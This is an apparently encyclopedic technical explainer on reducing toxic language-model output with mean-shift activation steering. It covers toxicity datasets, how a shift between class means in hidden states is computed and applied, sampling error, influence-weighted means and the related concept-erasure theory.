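# Reducing toxic text from language models by shifting hidden states toward the non-toxic class mean

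## Toxic text, hidden states and the idea of a shift

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the text so far, and writes by drawing words from those probabilities. Models trained on web pages sometimes write insults, slurs and threats, even after harmless openings. Mean shift makes such output rarer without retraining the model. It changes the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each word. A developer averages the hidden states over toxic sentences and over non-toxic sentences, subtracts the toxic average from the non-toxic one, and adds the result to the hidden states while the model writes. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) worked out the mathematics of the method in *Representation Surgery*, under the name mean matching. Mean shift is a form of activation steering, a family of methods that alter the numbers a model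 computes as it writes without changing its trained weights.

### Why a harmless prompt can end in abuse

Training adjusts a model until it predicts its training text well, so any pattern in that text, including abuse, keeps some probability in the model's output. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used an automatic toxicity classifier to measure abuse in the training text of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. That text consists of about 8 million web documents, which OpenAI collected by following links on Reddit. OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive Reddit communities, yet 4.3% of the documents scored 0.5 or higher on the classifier's scale from 0 to 1. At least 63,000 of the documents had also been shared in communities that Reddit banned or quarantined.

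Even a few percent of toxic text matters, because a model that writes many texts will sooner or later produce an unlikely one. When Gehman and colleagues let GPT-2 write without a prompt, the most toxic of 100 short texts had an expected toxicity score of 0.65. For 48% of the prompts that the classifier rated non-toxic, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. Some prompts led every model in the study to produce highly toxic text. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, but the innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase such as "full of".

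Gehman and colleagues also changed the training text. Further training on non-toxic web documents lowered the figure of 48% to 23%, and further training on toxic documents raised it to 77%. This is good evidence that the training text is a cause, but it does not make the prompt irrelevant. CTRL, a model that takes a code for the kind of text it should write, still produced toxic continuations for 44% of the non-toxic prompts when given the code for Wikipedia text.

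### What "toxic" means in the two main datasets

Studies of mean shift need labelled text both to compute the averages and to test the result, and they usually use a different source for each.

Singh and colleagues computed the averages from the Jigsaw comments, which Jigsaw, a unit of Google, released in 2017 for a public competition, the Toxic Comment Classification Challenge. Here, "toxic" means that human readers judged a complete comment to be toxic.

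The test prompts come from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset that Gehman and colleagues built. They scored sentences from a large collection of English web text and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, 100,000 in all, because a random sample would have contained very little abuse. They then split each sentence in half, used the first half as the prompt, and scored both halves separately. The prompts average about 12 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). About 22,000 count as toxic and 77,000 as non-toxic. The toxicity scores of the two halves are almost uncorrelated (−0.08). Usually only one half is abusive, so many of the harmless prompts come from sentences that a human writer finished with an insult.

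All of these scores come from Perspective API, a commercial classifier. Its definition of toxicity is "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment; likely to make people leave a discussion". Its makers trained it on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites, and calibrated it so that a score of 0.7 means a 70% probability that the text is toxic. Researchers typically compute the shift from human judgements but measure its effect with this classifier, which only estimates human judgement. It relies heavily on swearwords and overestimates the toxicity of harmless text that mentions minorities.

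### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) explains the design with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". Suppose a model has received this sentence up to and including the word "it" and has to predict what comes next.

The software first splits the text into tokens. It looks up a vector for each token in a table and combines it with information about the token's position. This vector has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 model and 1,600 in the largest. Each token's vector then passes through the same stack of layers, from a dozen in small models to 96 or more in large ones.

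A layer does its work in two steps. The attention step computes a weighted sum of information from the current token and the tokens before it. For "it", the weights on "chicken" and "road" are high, since the pronoun could refer to either. The feedforward step, a small neural network, then processes each token's vector separately. Neither step overwrites the vector that came in. Each adds its output to it, and this running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all previous layers. For the token at position $i$, after layer $l$,

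$$h_i^{(l)} = e_i + \sum_{k=1}^{l}\left(a_i^{(k)} + f_i^{(k)}\right),$$

where $e_i$ is the initial vector and $a_i^{(k)}$ and $f_i^{(k)}$ are the outputs of the attention and feedforward steps in layer $k$. The vector $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of that token at that layer.

The output layer multiplies the last layer's hidden state for "it" by a matrix to get one number per token in the vocabulary, then converts these numbers into probabilities. "Was" will have a high probability. The software draws a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure for the next position.

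Attention runs only from a token to earlier ones, so only the last token's hidden state can contain information from the complete text. Singh and colleagues therefore use it to represent a whole sentence. Developers can intervene in the residual stream because each layer adds its output to it. A vector that a developer adds has the same form as a layer's output, and all later layers process it along with everything else. Elhage and colleagues note that information stays in the stream unless a later layer actively removes it.

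### Toxicity as a direction

Adding one fixed vector to every hidden state makes sense only if toxicity corresponds, at least roughly, to one direction in the space of hidden states, so that a step along it makes the text more toxic and a step back makes it less so. This is a case of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode many concepts a person would recognise as directions. If it is true, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) puts the matter, steering reduces to finding a vector $v$ and a weight $\alpha$ for the formula

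$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v.$$

The support for the hypothesis is considerable but indirect. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, cite the success of probes (small linear classifiers that recover facts from hidden states) and the older finding that sums and differences of word vectors capture relations between meanings. However, a probe can succeed even when a single direction leaves out part of the concept. Toxic text includes threats, slurs and plain swearing, and a model may not encode them all in the same way, although mean shift assumes that one vector is enough. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, allows for such differences by testing methods that sort hidden states into clusters and move each along its own mixture of shifts.

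### Measuring toxicity and damage

Most experiments follow the procedure of Gehman and colleagues. The model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long, and the classifier scores all of them. Expected maximum toxicity is the score of the worst continuation, averaged over the $N$ prompts:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\ \max_{1\le j\le 25}\ s(p,j),$$

where $s(p,j)$ is the score of continuation $j$ of prompt $p$. The measure describes bad luck more than typical behaviour, and it depends on the number of attempts. For GPT-2 without a prompt it is 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100, so two studies are comparable only if they drew equally many.

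Toxicity probability has two definitions. Gehman and colleagues count the share of *prompts* for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. Singh and colleagues say their evaluation follows the same scheme, but they describe the share of *completions* that score above 0.5. If a model wrote exactly one toxic continuation for every prompt, the first definition would give 100% and the second 4%.

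A model that wrote nothing but full stops would do very well on both measures, and every study therefore needs some check for damage. The usual one is perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$ it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that some language model assigns to each token. A perplexity of 20 means that this model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. Researchers read lower values as more fluent text. They do not all use the same judge, though: Singh and colleagues score the steered text with GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of the model they steer, while *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) uses the steered model itself in its untouched state. Perplexities from different judges are not comparable. Nor is a low value always good news,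 since text that repeats one phrase is easy to predict. Singh and colleagues accordingly also report how many different words and word sequences the output contains, and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* reports how closely the continuation resembles the prompt.

Measuring the steered model's own perplexity on ordinary human writing can also show damage to the model directly. If the perplexity rises, the shift has made the model worse at predicting normal language.

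Fluent text can still be wrong, so researchers also test the model's general knowledge with and without the shift. The most common test is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Each question has four options, so guessing yields a score of 25% on average. A lower score with the shift suggests that it affected more than toxicity.

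### From single sentences to class averages

The term "steering vector" goes back to Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They tested whether adding a vector to the hidden states of the smallest GPT-2 could make it write a particular sentence. For each target sentence, they started from a random vector and adjusted it in many small steps, by gradient descent, to make the sentence as probable as they could. This worked almost perfectly in the middle layers, but it was laborious because every sentence needed its own search.

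The same paper contains an early form of the class average. Subramani and colleagues found a steering vector for each of 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant reviews, averaged the vectors in each class and subtracted one average from the other. Adding 1.5 times the result to the vector for "the desserts were very bland" made the model write that the desserts were very tasty. Large multiples often produced repetitive text. However, they averaged vectors found by search, not the hidden states a model produces when it reads a sentence.

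Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, removed the need for a search. Their method, Activation Addition, needs only two short prompts with opposite meanings, such as "Love" and "Hate". It pads the shorter prompt to the same number of tokens as the longer one, runs each through the model and records the residual stream just before a chosen layer. It then subtracts the "Hate" values from the "Love" values, multiplies the difference by a coefficient, and adds the resulting vector to the residual stream of the user's prompt at a chosen position before the model continues its computation. The layer and the coefficient come from trial and error. In one of their examples, adding the vector changed the continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to a declaration of love.

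Two words are a thin basis for a concept. Whatever else distinguishes "Love" from "Hate" inside the model goes into the vector too, and averages over many sentences are a remedy. Jorgensen and colleagues explain why with a simple model of the hidden state,

$$x_i = \alpha_i f + b + v_i,$$

where $f$ is the direction of the concept, $\alpha_i$ its strength in example $i$, $b$ an offset common to all hidden states and $v_i$ everything peculiar to that example. In an average over many examples the peculiarities cancel, provided that they scatter evenly around zero, and $\bar\alpha f + b$ remains. The offset is large. When Jorgensen and colleagues averaged hidden states over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, the vocabulary items closest to each of the three averages were the same words, among them "unthinkable" and "enormous". Once they subtracted the average over general training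 text, the fantasy vector lay closest to "enchanted" and "mystical".

Subtracting the average of an opposite class removes the offset just as well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traces this step to Contrastive Activation Addition, in which Panickssery and colleagues (2024) average the differences between positive and negative examples of a behaviour. Singh and colleagues apply the same subtraction to toxic and non-toxic Jigsaw comments. But if the toxic comments are also shorter, angrier or more often about politics, averaging does not cancel those differences, and they stay in the vector however much data is used.

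To apply mean shift, a developer runs labelled toxic and non-toxic sentences through a model and averages the hidden states of each class at one layer. Subtracting the toxic mean from the non-toxic mean gives the difference vector. While the model generates text, the developer adds this vector, or a multiple of it, to the hidden state at that layer, either at every token or only where the state looks toxic.

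## Computing the class means and applying the shift

Mean shift has a preparation stage, which a developer does once, and a generation stage, which repeats for every token the model generates. Singh and colleagues tested the following version on GPT-2 large.

1. Collect sentences that human readers have labelled toxic or non-toxic, equally many of each.
2. Run every sentence through the model and keep the hidden state of its last token at the last layer.
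3. Average these states over the toxic sentences to get the toxic mean $\mu_t$, and over the non-toxic sentences to get the non-toxic mean $\mu_n$.
4. Subtract to get the difference vector $d = \mu_n - \mu_t$.
5. Give the model a prompt. Once it has computed the last layer's hidden state $h$ for the newest token, measure the distance from $h$ to each mean.
6. If $h$ lies closer to the toxic mean, replace it with $h + d$. Otherwise leave it alone.
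7. Let the output layer turn the state into probabilities, draw a token, add it to the text and return to step 5.

The preparation produces two vectors, each with 1,280 numbers in GPT-2 large. Each generated token then requires two distance calculations and at most one addition, which is trivial beside the hundreds of millions of multiplications the model already performs. The other methods in Singh and colleagues' comparison need either further training or gradient calculations during generation.

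Step 6 applies the full shift. For other steering strengths, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* uses a formula that works for any map $g$ from old states to new ones:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(g(h) - h).$$

For mean shift, $g(h) = h + d$, so the formula reduces to $h' = h + \alpha d$. A strength of 1 moves the toxic mean exactly onto the non-toxic mean, but it is not necessarily the best value in practice. The multiples used in related work vary widely. Jorgensen and colleagues multiplied their story-genre vectors by 60 at layer 3 of the smallest GPT-2, but by 3 at layer 25 of Llama-2 7B.

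### Which states to average

Singh and colleagues keep one state per sentence. Jorgensen and colleagues average over all token positions in their example texts, which gives a comment of 100 tokens ten times the weight of a comment of 10. *Steering by Influence* avoids this by averaging over the tokens of each comment first, so that every comment contributes one vector.

The last token's state represents a finished sentence, but the shift is applied at every step of generation, usually before the sentence is finished. Singh and colleagues give this mismatch as a possible reason their results fall short of the best methods.

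*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* collects hidden states under conditions closer to generation. Each prompt in RealToxicityPrompts is half a sentence, and the states come from its last token, where the model starts to write. A prompt counts as toxic if its classifier score is at least 0.5 and as non-toxic if it is at most 0.25. The study drops the prompts in between, removes repeated openings and balances the two classes. Dropping the middle scores makes the classes more distinct, but the labels come from a classifier rather than human readers.

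In both designs, the label describes text that the model has already processed. Mean shift also assumes that processing abuse puts the model in a state that leads it to generate abuse. This is plausible, since a model that predicts text well should continue it in the same tone, but a model can process abuse without being likely to generate it, or be likely to generate it after harmless text. With labels based on the prompt, the non-toxic mean includes the states of harmless prompts that a human writer finished with an insult, even when the model already gives the insult a high probability.

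### The nearest-mean test

The mathematical version of the method shifts a state if the text behind it is toxic. During generation the text is unlabelled and incomplete, so the software needs a substitute for the label. In a separate experiment on gender bias in biographies, Singh and colleagues used a small neural network as the substitute, and it recognised the person's gender from the hidden state with 96.8% accuracy. For toxicity they compared distances to the two means, as in steps 5 and 6, and found that this controlled generation better than trained classifiers did. They do not explain why, but a classifier trained on finished comments may pick up details that half-written sentences lack, and a comparison of two averages may be less prone to this.

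The test uses the same vector as the shift. Writing out the squared distances gives

$$\|h-\mu_t\|^2 - \|h-\mu_n\|^2 = 2\,d\cdot(h-m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_t+\mu_n),$$

so $h$ lies closer to the toxic mean exactly when $d\cdot(h-m)$ is negative. The boundary between the two sides is therefore flat. It passes through the midpoint $m$ between the means and stands at right angles to the difference vector. It is convenient to measure a state's position relative to this boundary as

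$$s(h) = \frac{d\cdot(h-m)}{\|d\|^2}.$$

On this scale, the toxic mean is at −0.5, the boundary is at 0, and the non-toxic mean is at 0.5. A full shift adds 1 to any state's position.

Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to illustrate the shift. Suppose the toxic mean is (4, 1) and the non-toxic mean is (1, 5), so the difference vector is (−3, 4). Suppose also that two states, (5, 2) and (8, −4), lie on the toxic side.

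| State | Distance to toxic mean | Distance to non-toxic mean | Position $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | 1.41 | 5.00 | −0.46 |
| shifted to (2, 6) | 5.39 | 1.41 | 0.54 |
| (8, −4) | 6.40 | 11.40 | −1.78 |
| shifted to (5, 0) | 1.41 | 6.40 | −0.78 |

The first state crosses to the non-toxic side, but the second stays on the toxic side because it started more than one shift away from the boundary. Any state with a position below −1 will also stay there. Mean shift moves every toxic state by the same vector, so a state that was extreme among toxic states is just as extreme after the move. Singh and colleagues prove that the shift is the smallest change that makes the two class means equal, but many individual states can remain on the toxic side.

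A greater strength moves distant states to the non-toxic side but moves nearer ones too far, so no single strength suits both. At strength 2, the state (8, −4) moves to (2, 4), which is 1.41 from the non-toxic mean, while the state (5, 2) moves to (−1, 10), which is 5.39 from it.

The test also introduces a jump at the boundary. A state at position −0.01 moves to 0.99, well past the average non-toxic state, while a nearly identical state at 0.01 does not move. Shifting every state removes the jump, but it also moves harmless states, and the average non-toxic state ends up at 1.5, where there were few states before. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* accepts this drawback for its own steering method, a trained neural network that alters every state and does not require judging toxicity while the model generates text.

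### Why one class mean is not enough

It might seem simpler to add the non-toxic mean itself, without subtracting anything. The formula behind mean-centring, in which Jorgensen and colleagues subtract an overall average from a class average, shows why this fails. It splits each hidden state into a multiple of the concept's direction, a shared offset and a remainder: $x_i = \alpha_i f + b + v_i$. With toxicity as the concept, averaging within each class and subtracting gives

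$$d = \mu_n - \mu_t = (\bar\alpha_n - \bar\alpha_t)\,f + (\bar v_n - \bar v_t).$$

The offset cancels exactly. The coefficient of $f$ is negative because non-toxic text is less toxic. The last term contains whatever averaging has not removed, such as differences in topic.

Adding $\mu_n$ alone would add the offset a second time. In the example above, the midpoint (2.5, 3) can represent the offset, and the non-toxic mean (1, 5) is the sum of (2.5, 3) and (−1.5, 2). Only the second vector relates to toxicity, and it is the shorter of the two.

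The extra offset does harm because a transformer rescales its hidden states to a standard size before using them. If a state consists of a large offset and a small remainder that carries the meaning of the text, doubling the offset and then rescaling roughly halves the remainder. Jorgensen and colleagues steered GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on six word tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Accuracy was 45.7% when they subtracted the average of general text and 29.2% when they did not.

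It is uncertain why models have such an offset. In GPT-2 XL, hidden states initially point in rather different directions but become much more similar in direction after the first layer, so the offset does not come only from the initial token vectors. In *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, ojorgensen (2023) guesses that the offset lets the model represent how strong a feature is. Normalisation would make a weak and a strong version of the same vector identical, but if both are added to a common offset, they still point in different directions afterwards.

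Subtracting the average of either general text or the opposite class removes the offset, but the resulting vectors keep different features. ojorgensen shows this with a vector for sports stories. With the average of general text subtracted, the vector's nearest vocabulary items included "swirling" and "clenched", which suit dramatic stories of any kind. With the average of stories in several genres subtracted, they included "scoreboard" and "spectators". By the same reasoning, subtracting the average of non-toxic comments from that of toxic comments is better than subtracting the average of general web text, because it also removes what is typical of comments in general.

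However, using an opposite class brings in that class's own features. The vector "Love" minus "Hate" adds love and removes hate, and ojorgensen points out that these are separate changes unless love and hate are exact opposites inside the model. Similarly, if non-toxic comments are often polite, the difference vector may add politeness as well as remove abuse. ojorgensen presents this account as an informed opinion, supported by examples but not yet by a systematic experiment.

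### How many sentences are enough

A developer has only a sample of sentences, so the computed means differ somewhat from the means over all possible sentences. In one dimension, the average of $n$ independent values has an expected squared error equal to their variance divided by $n$. Summing over all dimensions gives the trace of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (the sum of the variances) divided by $n$. The errors of the two class means are independent, so they add up:

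$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat d - d\|^2 = \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_t}{n_t} + \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_n}{n_n},$$

where $\hat d$ is the difference vector from the sample.

Suppose the hidden state has 1,280 dimensions, each with a variance of 1. With 32 sentences per class, the expected squared error in the estimated difference between the class means is 2 × 1,280/32 = 80, which gives an error vector about 8.9 long. With 2,000 sentences per class, the length falls to about 1.1. How far these errors turn the estimated vector depends on the length of the true difference. If that length is 5, the estimate from 32 sentences per class will typically point about 61 degrees away from the true difference, and the estimate from 2,000 will be about 13 degrees off.

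The estimation error spreads over all 1,280 dimensions, and its standard deviation along the true difference between the class means is only 0.25, even with 32 sentences. The shift therefore still moves hidden states about the right distance toward the non-toxic side. The small sample also adds a large push perpendicular to the true difference, in a random direction that is unrelated to toxicity and stays the same at every step.

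Using few examples reduces the accuracy of the nearest-mean test more than it weakens the shift. If the states in each class followed a normal distribution with these variances, the test would classify about 99% of them correctly with the exact difference vector, but only about 89% with the vector estimated from 32 sentences per class. A developer with few examples might therefore do better to shift every state than to rely on the test, if the additional damage to harmless text is acceptable.

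*Steering by Influence* gives some evidence that small samples can be enough. It steered two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, toward true answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, using either 32 or 1,024 contrasting examples. With a standard method based on class statistics, the average probability of the true answers in Gemma rose from 0.336 without steering to 0.396 with 32 examples and 0.400 with 1,024. In Llama, it rose from 0.396 to 0.448 and 0.447. These results may not carry over to shifting toward a non-toxic mean, because they concern truthfulness and the method also rescales each dimension.

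In real models the variances are unequal, so the error is largest along the dimensions that vary most. The formula also requires independent examples, and averaging over all tokens violates this because tokens from the same comment share an author and a subject, which makes their hidden states similar. If the correlation between them is 0.3, a comment of 50 tokens reduces the error only as much as about three independent tokens would. Two thousand such comments contain 100,000 tokens but reduce the error only as much as about 6,000 independent ones.

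More data does not help if the labels are biased or if the last token of a comment is the wrong position to take the hidden state from, because the class means then converge to the wrong vectors.

### Weighting the examples

An ordinary class mean for toxicity gives a mildly rude comment the same weight as a violent threat. *Steering by Influence* (October 2026) gives more weight to comments that express the concept strongly. It finds them with influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one text counted slightly more in training.

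The calculation starts from a set of short openings, each with one toxic and one neutral continuation. For each opening the study computes in which direction the model's weights would have to change to make the toxic continuation more probable relative to the neutral one. It scales these directions to equal length and averages them into a single direction $q$. A comment $z$ then receives the score

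$$I(z) = -\,q^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z),$$

where $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient of the model's prediction error on the comment. The score is high if training on the comment would make toxic continuations more probable. The matrix $G$ estimates how sensitive the model's other predictions are to each change in its weights, and the constant $\lambda$ keeps the inverse stable. Together they reduce the score of comments that would raise toxicity only by disturbing the model in general.

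The study calculates the score separately for each layer, since a comment can matter a great deal at one depth and hardly at all at another. It then standardises the scores and converts them into positive weights that sum to 1. A temperature setting controls how unequal the weights are. To suppress toxicity, the study weights the toxic comments and leaves the non-toxic ones equal, so the toxic mean becomes

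$$\mu_t = \sum_m w_m h_m .$$

*Steering by Influence* tests maps that stretch or compress each dimension as well as shift it, rather than a plain mean shift, and applies them at many layers. One method calculates the map for each layer in turn from a formula, and another trains the maps for all layers jointly. If the stretching factor were 1 everywhere, the formula would reduce to a shift by the difference between the means. The maps were estimated from 2,000 Jigsaw comments per class, and another language model classified the output as toxic or non-toxic.

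| Model and method | Judged toxic, main test | Judged toxic, RealToxicityPrompts | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, untouched | 34.4% | 10.7% | 32.3 | 55.0% |
| Formula, equal weights | 8.3% | 1.6% | 32.4 | 52.4% |
| Formula, influence weights | 3.1% | 1.6% | 51.6 | 43.8% |
| Joint training, equal weights | 9.5% | 4.1% | 32.4 | 52.0% |
| Joint training, influence weights | 1.8% | 3.4% | 34.6 | 52.0% |
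| Llama-3.2-3B, untouched | 26.8% | 12.3% | 24.2 | 56.2% |
| Formula, equal weights | 25.7% | 7.1% | 26.1 | 51.7% |
| Formula, influence weights | 17.7% | 6.4% | 34.7 | 27.6% |
| Joint training, equal weights | 10.1% | 4.7% | 25.5 | 55.4% |
| Joint training, influence weights | 5.2% | 3.9% | 25.1 | 55.4% |

In the main test, the weights reduced toxicity in both models, with both the formula and joint training. With the formula, they also did serious damage, and Llama's MMLU score fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing. They did little or no damage with joint training. On RealToxicityPrompts, the weights reduced toxicity by at most 0.8 percentage points, and they did not reduce it at all for Gemma with the formula.

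These comparisons do not settle whether the weights give a better direction or only a larger shift. A toxic mean that gives more weight to the most toxic comments probably lies further from the non-toxic mean, which makes a full shift larger. Adjusting the strengths until all methods did equal damage would separate the two explanations, but *Steering by Influence* leaves this experiment to future work.

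Unequal weights also increase the sampling error, because fewer comments determine the mean. The usual measure is the effective sample size, $1/\sum_m w_m^2$, which equals the number of comments when all weights are equal. For 1,000 Jigsaw comments, the study found values between 10 and 100 in the middle layers. With an effective sample size of 50 for the toxic comments, 1,000 equally weighted non-toxic comments, and 1,280 dimensions with unit variance, the error vector for the difference between the class means would be about 5.2 long, compared with 1.6 if the comments within each class had equal weights. This may account for some of the damage in the table. The weights are worthwhile only if the better examples make up for the additional noise.

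Weighting comments by how far their hidden states lie along a toxic direction takes less computation than using influence scores, but it is not a close substitute. The study compared the two rankings in Gemma and found a correlation of only about 0.32.

### What a shift does at the last layer

At the last layer it is possible to work out exactly what mean shift does to the model's choice of words. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* intervenes after the final normalisation, and its experimenters checked that the state at this point reproduces the model's word scores. Only the output layer remains, and it is linear. The score of token $w$ is $z_w = u_w \cdot h$, where $u_w$ is that token's row in the output matrix. With the shift it becomes

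$$z'_w = u_w\cdot(h+\alpha d) = z_w + \alpha\,u_w\cdot d .$$

The added term does not contain $h$. It is a fixed number for each token in the vocabulary, the same at every step and in every text. A developer could calculate the whole list once, add it to the scores directly and get the same output without touching any hidden state. If $\beta_w = \alpha\,u_w\cdot d$ is the entry for token $w$, its probability changes from $p(w)$ to

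$$p'(w) = \frac{p(w)\,e^{\beta_w}}{\sum_v p(v)\,e^{\beta_v}} .$$

Suppose a swearword has an entry of −2 and all other tokens have 0. The swearword's odds then fall by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, whatever the context. A probability of 10% becomes 1.5%, and one of 50% becomes 12%.

A last-layer shift without a test therefore applies a fixed penalty or bonus to each word. It penalizes "idiot" as much in a sentence about Dostoevsky's novel as in an insult. A threat made of ordinary words is hard to prevent because those words are also common in harmless text. Sampling error from a small sample also pushes the hidden state sideways, which gives every word a small random bonus or penalty that does not average out over longer text.

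The effect of a penalty depends on how the software chooses tokens. Singh and colleagues sample only from the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability, so a penalty can rule out a token completely by pushing it out of this group. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* always takes the token with the highest score, so a penalty has no effect unless it changes which token scores highest.

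Selective application makes the added amount depend on the context, but only in a simple way:

$$z'_w = \begin{cases} z_w + \alpha\,u_w\cdot d & \text{if } d\cdot(h-m) < 0,\\ z_w & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The list stays the same, and the test switches it on or off. If the test works well, "idiot" keeps its normal probability in the sentence about Dostoevsky and loses most of it in a quarrel. The benefit of the test depends on how well two averages can be used to distinguish these situations in the middle of a sentence.

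The shift has a less uniform effect if it comes just before the final normalisation rather than after it. Singh and colleagues say only that they intervene on the last hidden representation, which could mean either place. Normalisation divides the state by a measure of its size, and the size of $h + d$ differs from one state to the next. The pattern of penalties and bonuses is still the same for all contexts, but its strength varies, and the original scores are rescaled too.

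### What changes at an earlier layer

When the shift is applied at an earlier layer, the remaining layers process the shifted state before it reaches the output. These layers are nonlinear, so the same vector can raise a word's score in one context and lower it in another. This removes the main limit of the last-layer version, but it also means that the difference vector and the output matrix are not enough to predict the effect. The class means must come from the layer where the shift is applied, because the same concept can have a different direction at another layer.

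Attention complicates matters further. After the shift, the later layers still collect information from previous positions, and the software may have left those unmodified. Suppose that attention gives position $j$ the weight $a_j$ and passes on its state through a matrix $V$. If the weights themselves stay the same and normalisation is ignored, shifting the positions in a set $S$ changes the output of the attention step by

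$$\alpha\,V d \sum_{j\in S} a_j .$$

If 70% of the attention weight falls on an unmodified prompt, attention carries over only 30% of the shift. The current token's residual stream still contains the whole shift, but later layers keep adding information from the original prompt to it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* chooses the last layer because attention over unmodified positions partly undoes an earlier intervention. The problem should be greatest for the first new token, when every other position belongs to the prompt, and should lessen as shifted positions accumulate. A developer can avoid it by shifting the prompt's positions too, but this also changes how the model processes the prompt.

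Shifting hidden states at a layer before the last affects all the text that follows, because later layers use the shifted states when the model computes each new token. At the last layer, only the output layer uses the shifted state, so the shift can affect later tokens only through the token just sampled.

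## What the mathematics proves

Singh and colleagues prove two results about affine maps, which multiply a hidden state by a matrix and add a vector. Among affine maps that move only toxic states and make the two class means equal, adding the vector from the toxic mean to the non-toxic mean moves the states least. If the two classes must also have the same spread, a more complex affine map moves them least. Both results concern distances between hidden states, not the words a model generates. They build on a theorem about when a linear classifier can detect a concept.

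### Affine guardedness

A linear classifier gives each hidden state $h$ a score, $w\cdot h+b$, and uses the score to predict whether the text is toxic. Training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise a loss, which measures how wrong the scores are. The usual losses are convex, meaning that the loss at the average of several scores is never greater than the average of their losses. Hidden states are affinely guarded against toxicity if, for every convex loss, no linear classifier has a lower expected loss than the best classifier that gives every text the same score.

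Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that this condition holds exactly when the class means are equal. One direction follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the expected value of a convex function is at least the function's value at the expected input. If $p$ is the share of toxic texts, applying the inequality within each class gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,L(w\cdot h+b,\,y)\ \ge\ p\,L(w\cdot\mu_t+b,\,\text{toxic})+(1-p)\,L(w\cdot\mu_n+b,\,\text{non-toxic}).$$

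If $\mu_t=\mu_n$, both scores on the right side are equal, so the right side is the loss of a constant classifier. No choice of $w$ can achieve a lower loss than the best constant classifier.

The other direction requires only one convex loss for which a classifier can beat the best constant classifier when the class means differ. Logistic loss is an example. At the best constant classifier, the gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ is $p(1-p)\,d$, where $d$ is the difference vector. If $d$ is nonzero, moving $w$ a small step against $d$ lowers the loss below that of the constant classifier.

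The "no better than chance" guarantee holds only for convex losses, and accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose every non-toxic state is at 0 on some axis, while three quarters of the toxic states are at 1 and the rest at −3. Both means are 0, so the states are guarded. Yet a rule that calls everything above 0.5 toxic is right for 75% of the toxic texts and all of the non-toxic ones, or 87.5% overall if the classes are equally large. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about ranking, where a linear score can still be useful for placing toxic examples above non-toxic ones when the means are equal. It also warns against the common check of fitting and testing a logistic probe on the data used to equalise the means. A probe that minimises its loss on those data must give every example the same score, so its failure there is no evidence about new text.

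### Erasing toxicity and steering away from it

Belrose and colleagues wanted to erase concepts, such as a person's gender, so that a classifier could not use them. Mapping every state to zero would do this but would destroy everything else. Their method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), is the affine map that equalises the class means with the smallest average squared movement. For two classes and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of all states, their formula reduces to

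$$r(h)=h-\frac{d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}d}\;d,$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean. The fraction measures how far the state lies from the overall mean along the difference vector, with an allowance for correlations between dimensions, and the map removes that amount. LEACE therefore moves states along the same line as mean shift, but each by its own distance and without knowing its label. Both class means end up at $\mu$.

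Erasure moves both toxic and non-toxic text to the overall mean, which is the wrong target for reducing toxicity. Singh and colleagues argue that a model that can no longer distinguish toxic from non-toxic text may generate toxic text more often. This could happen through the word scores at the last layer. Suppose a swearword's average score is 3 after toxic text and −1 after harmless text, with equally many examples of each. Erasure makes both averages 1, so after a typical harmless text the swearword's odds rise more than sevenfold if the other scores stay the same. Mean shift makes both averages −1.

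The size of this effect depends on the data used to fit the eraser. If only 4% of the examples were toxic, the overall mean would be close to the non-toxic mean, and erasure would bring the swearword's average score to −0.84, almost the same as with mean shift. Singh and colleagues did not include LEACE in their comparison of toxic output, so the danger of erasure is an argument rather than an experimental finding.

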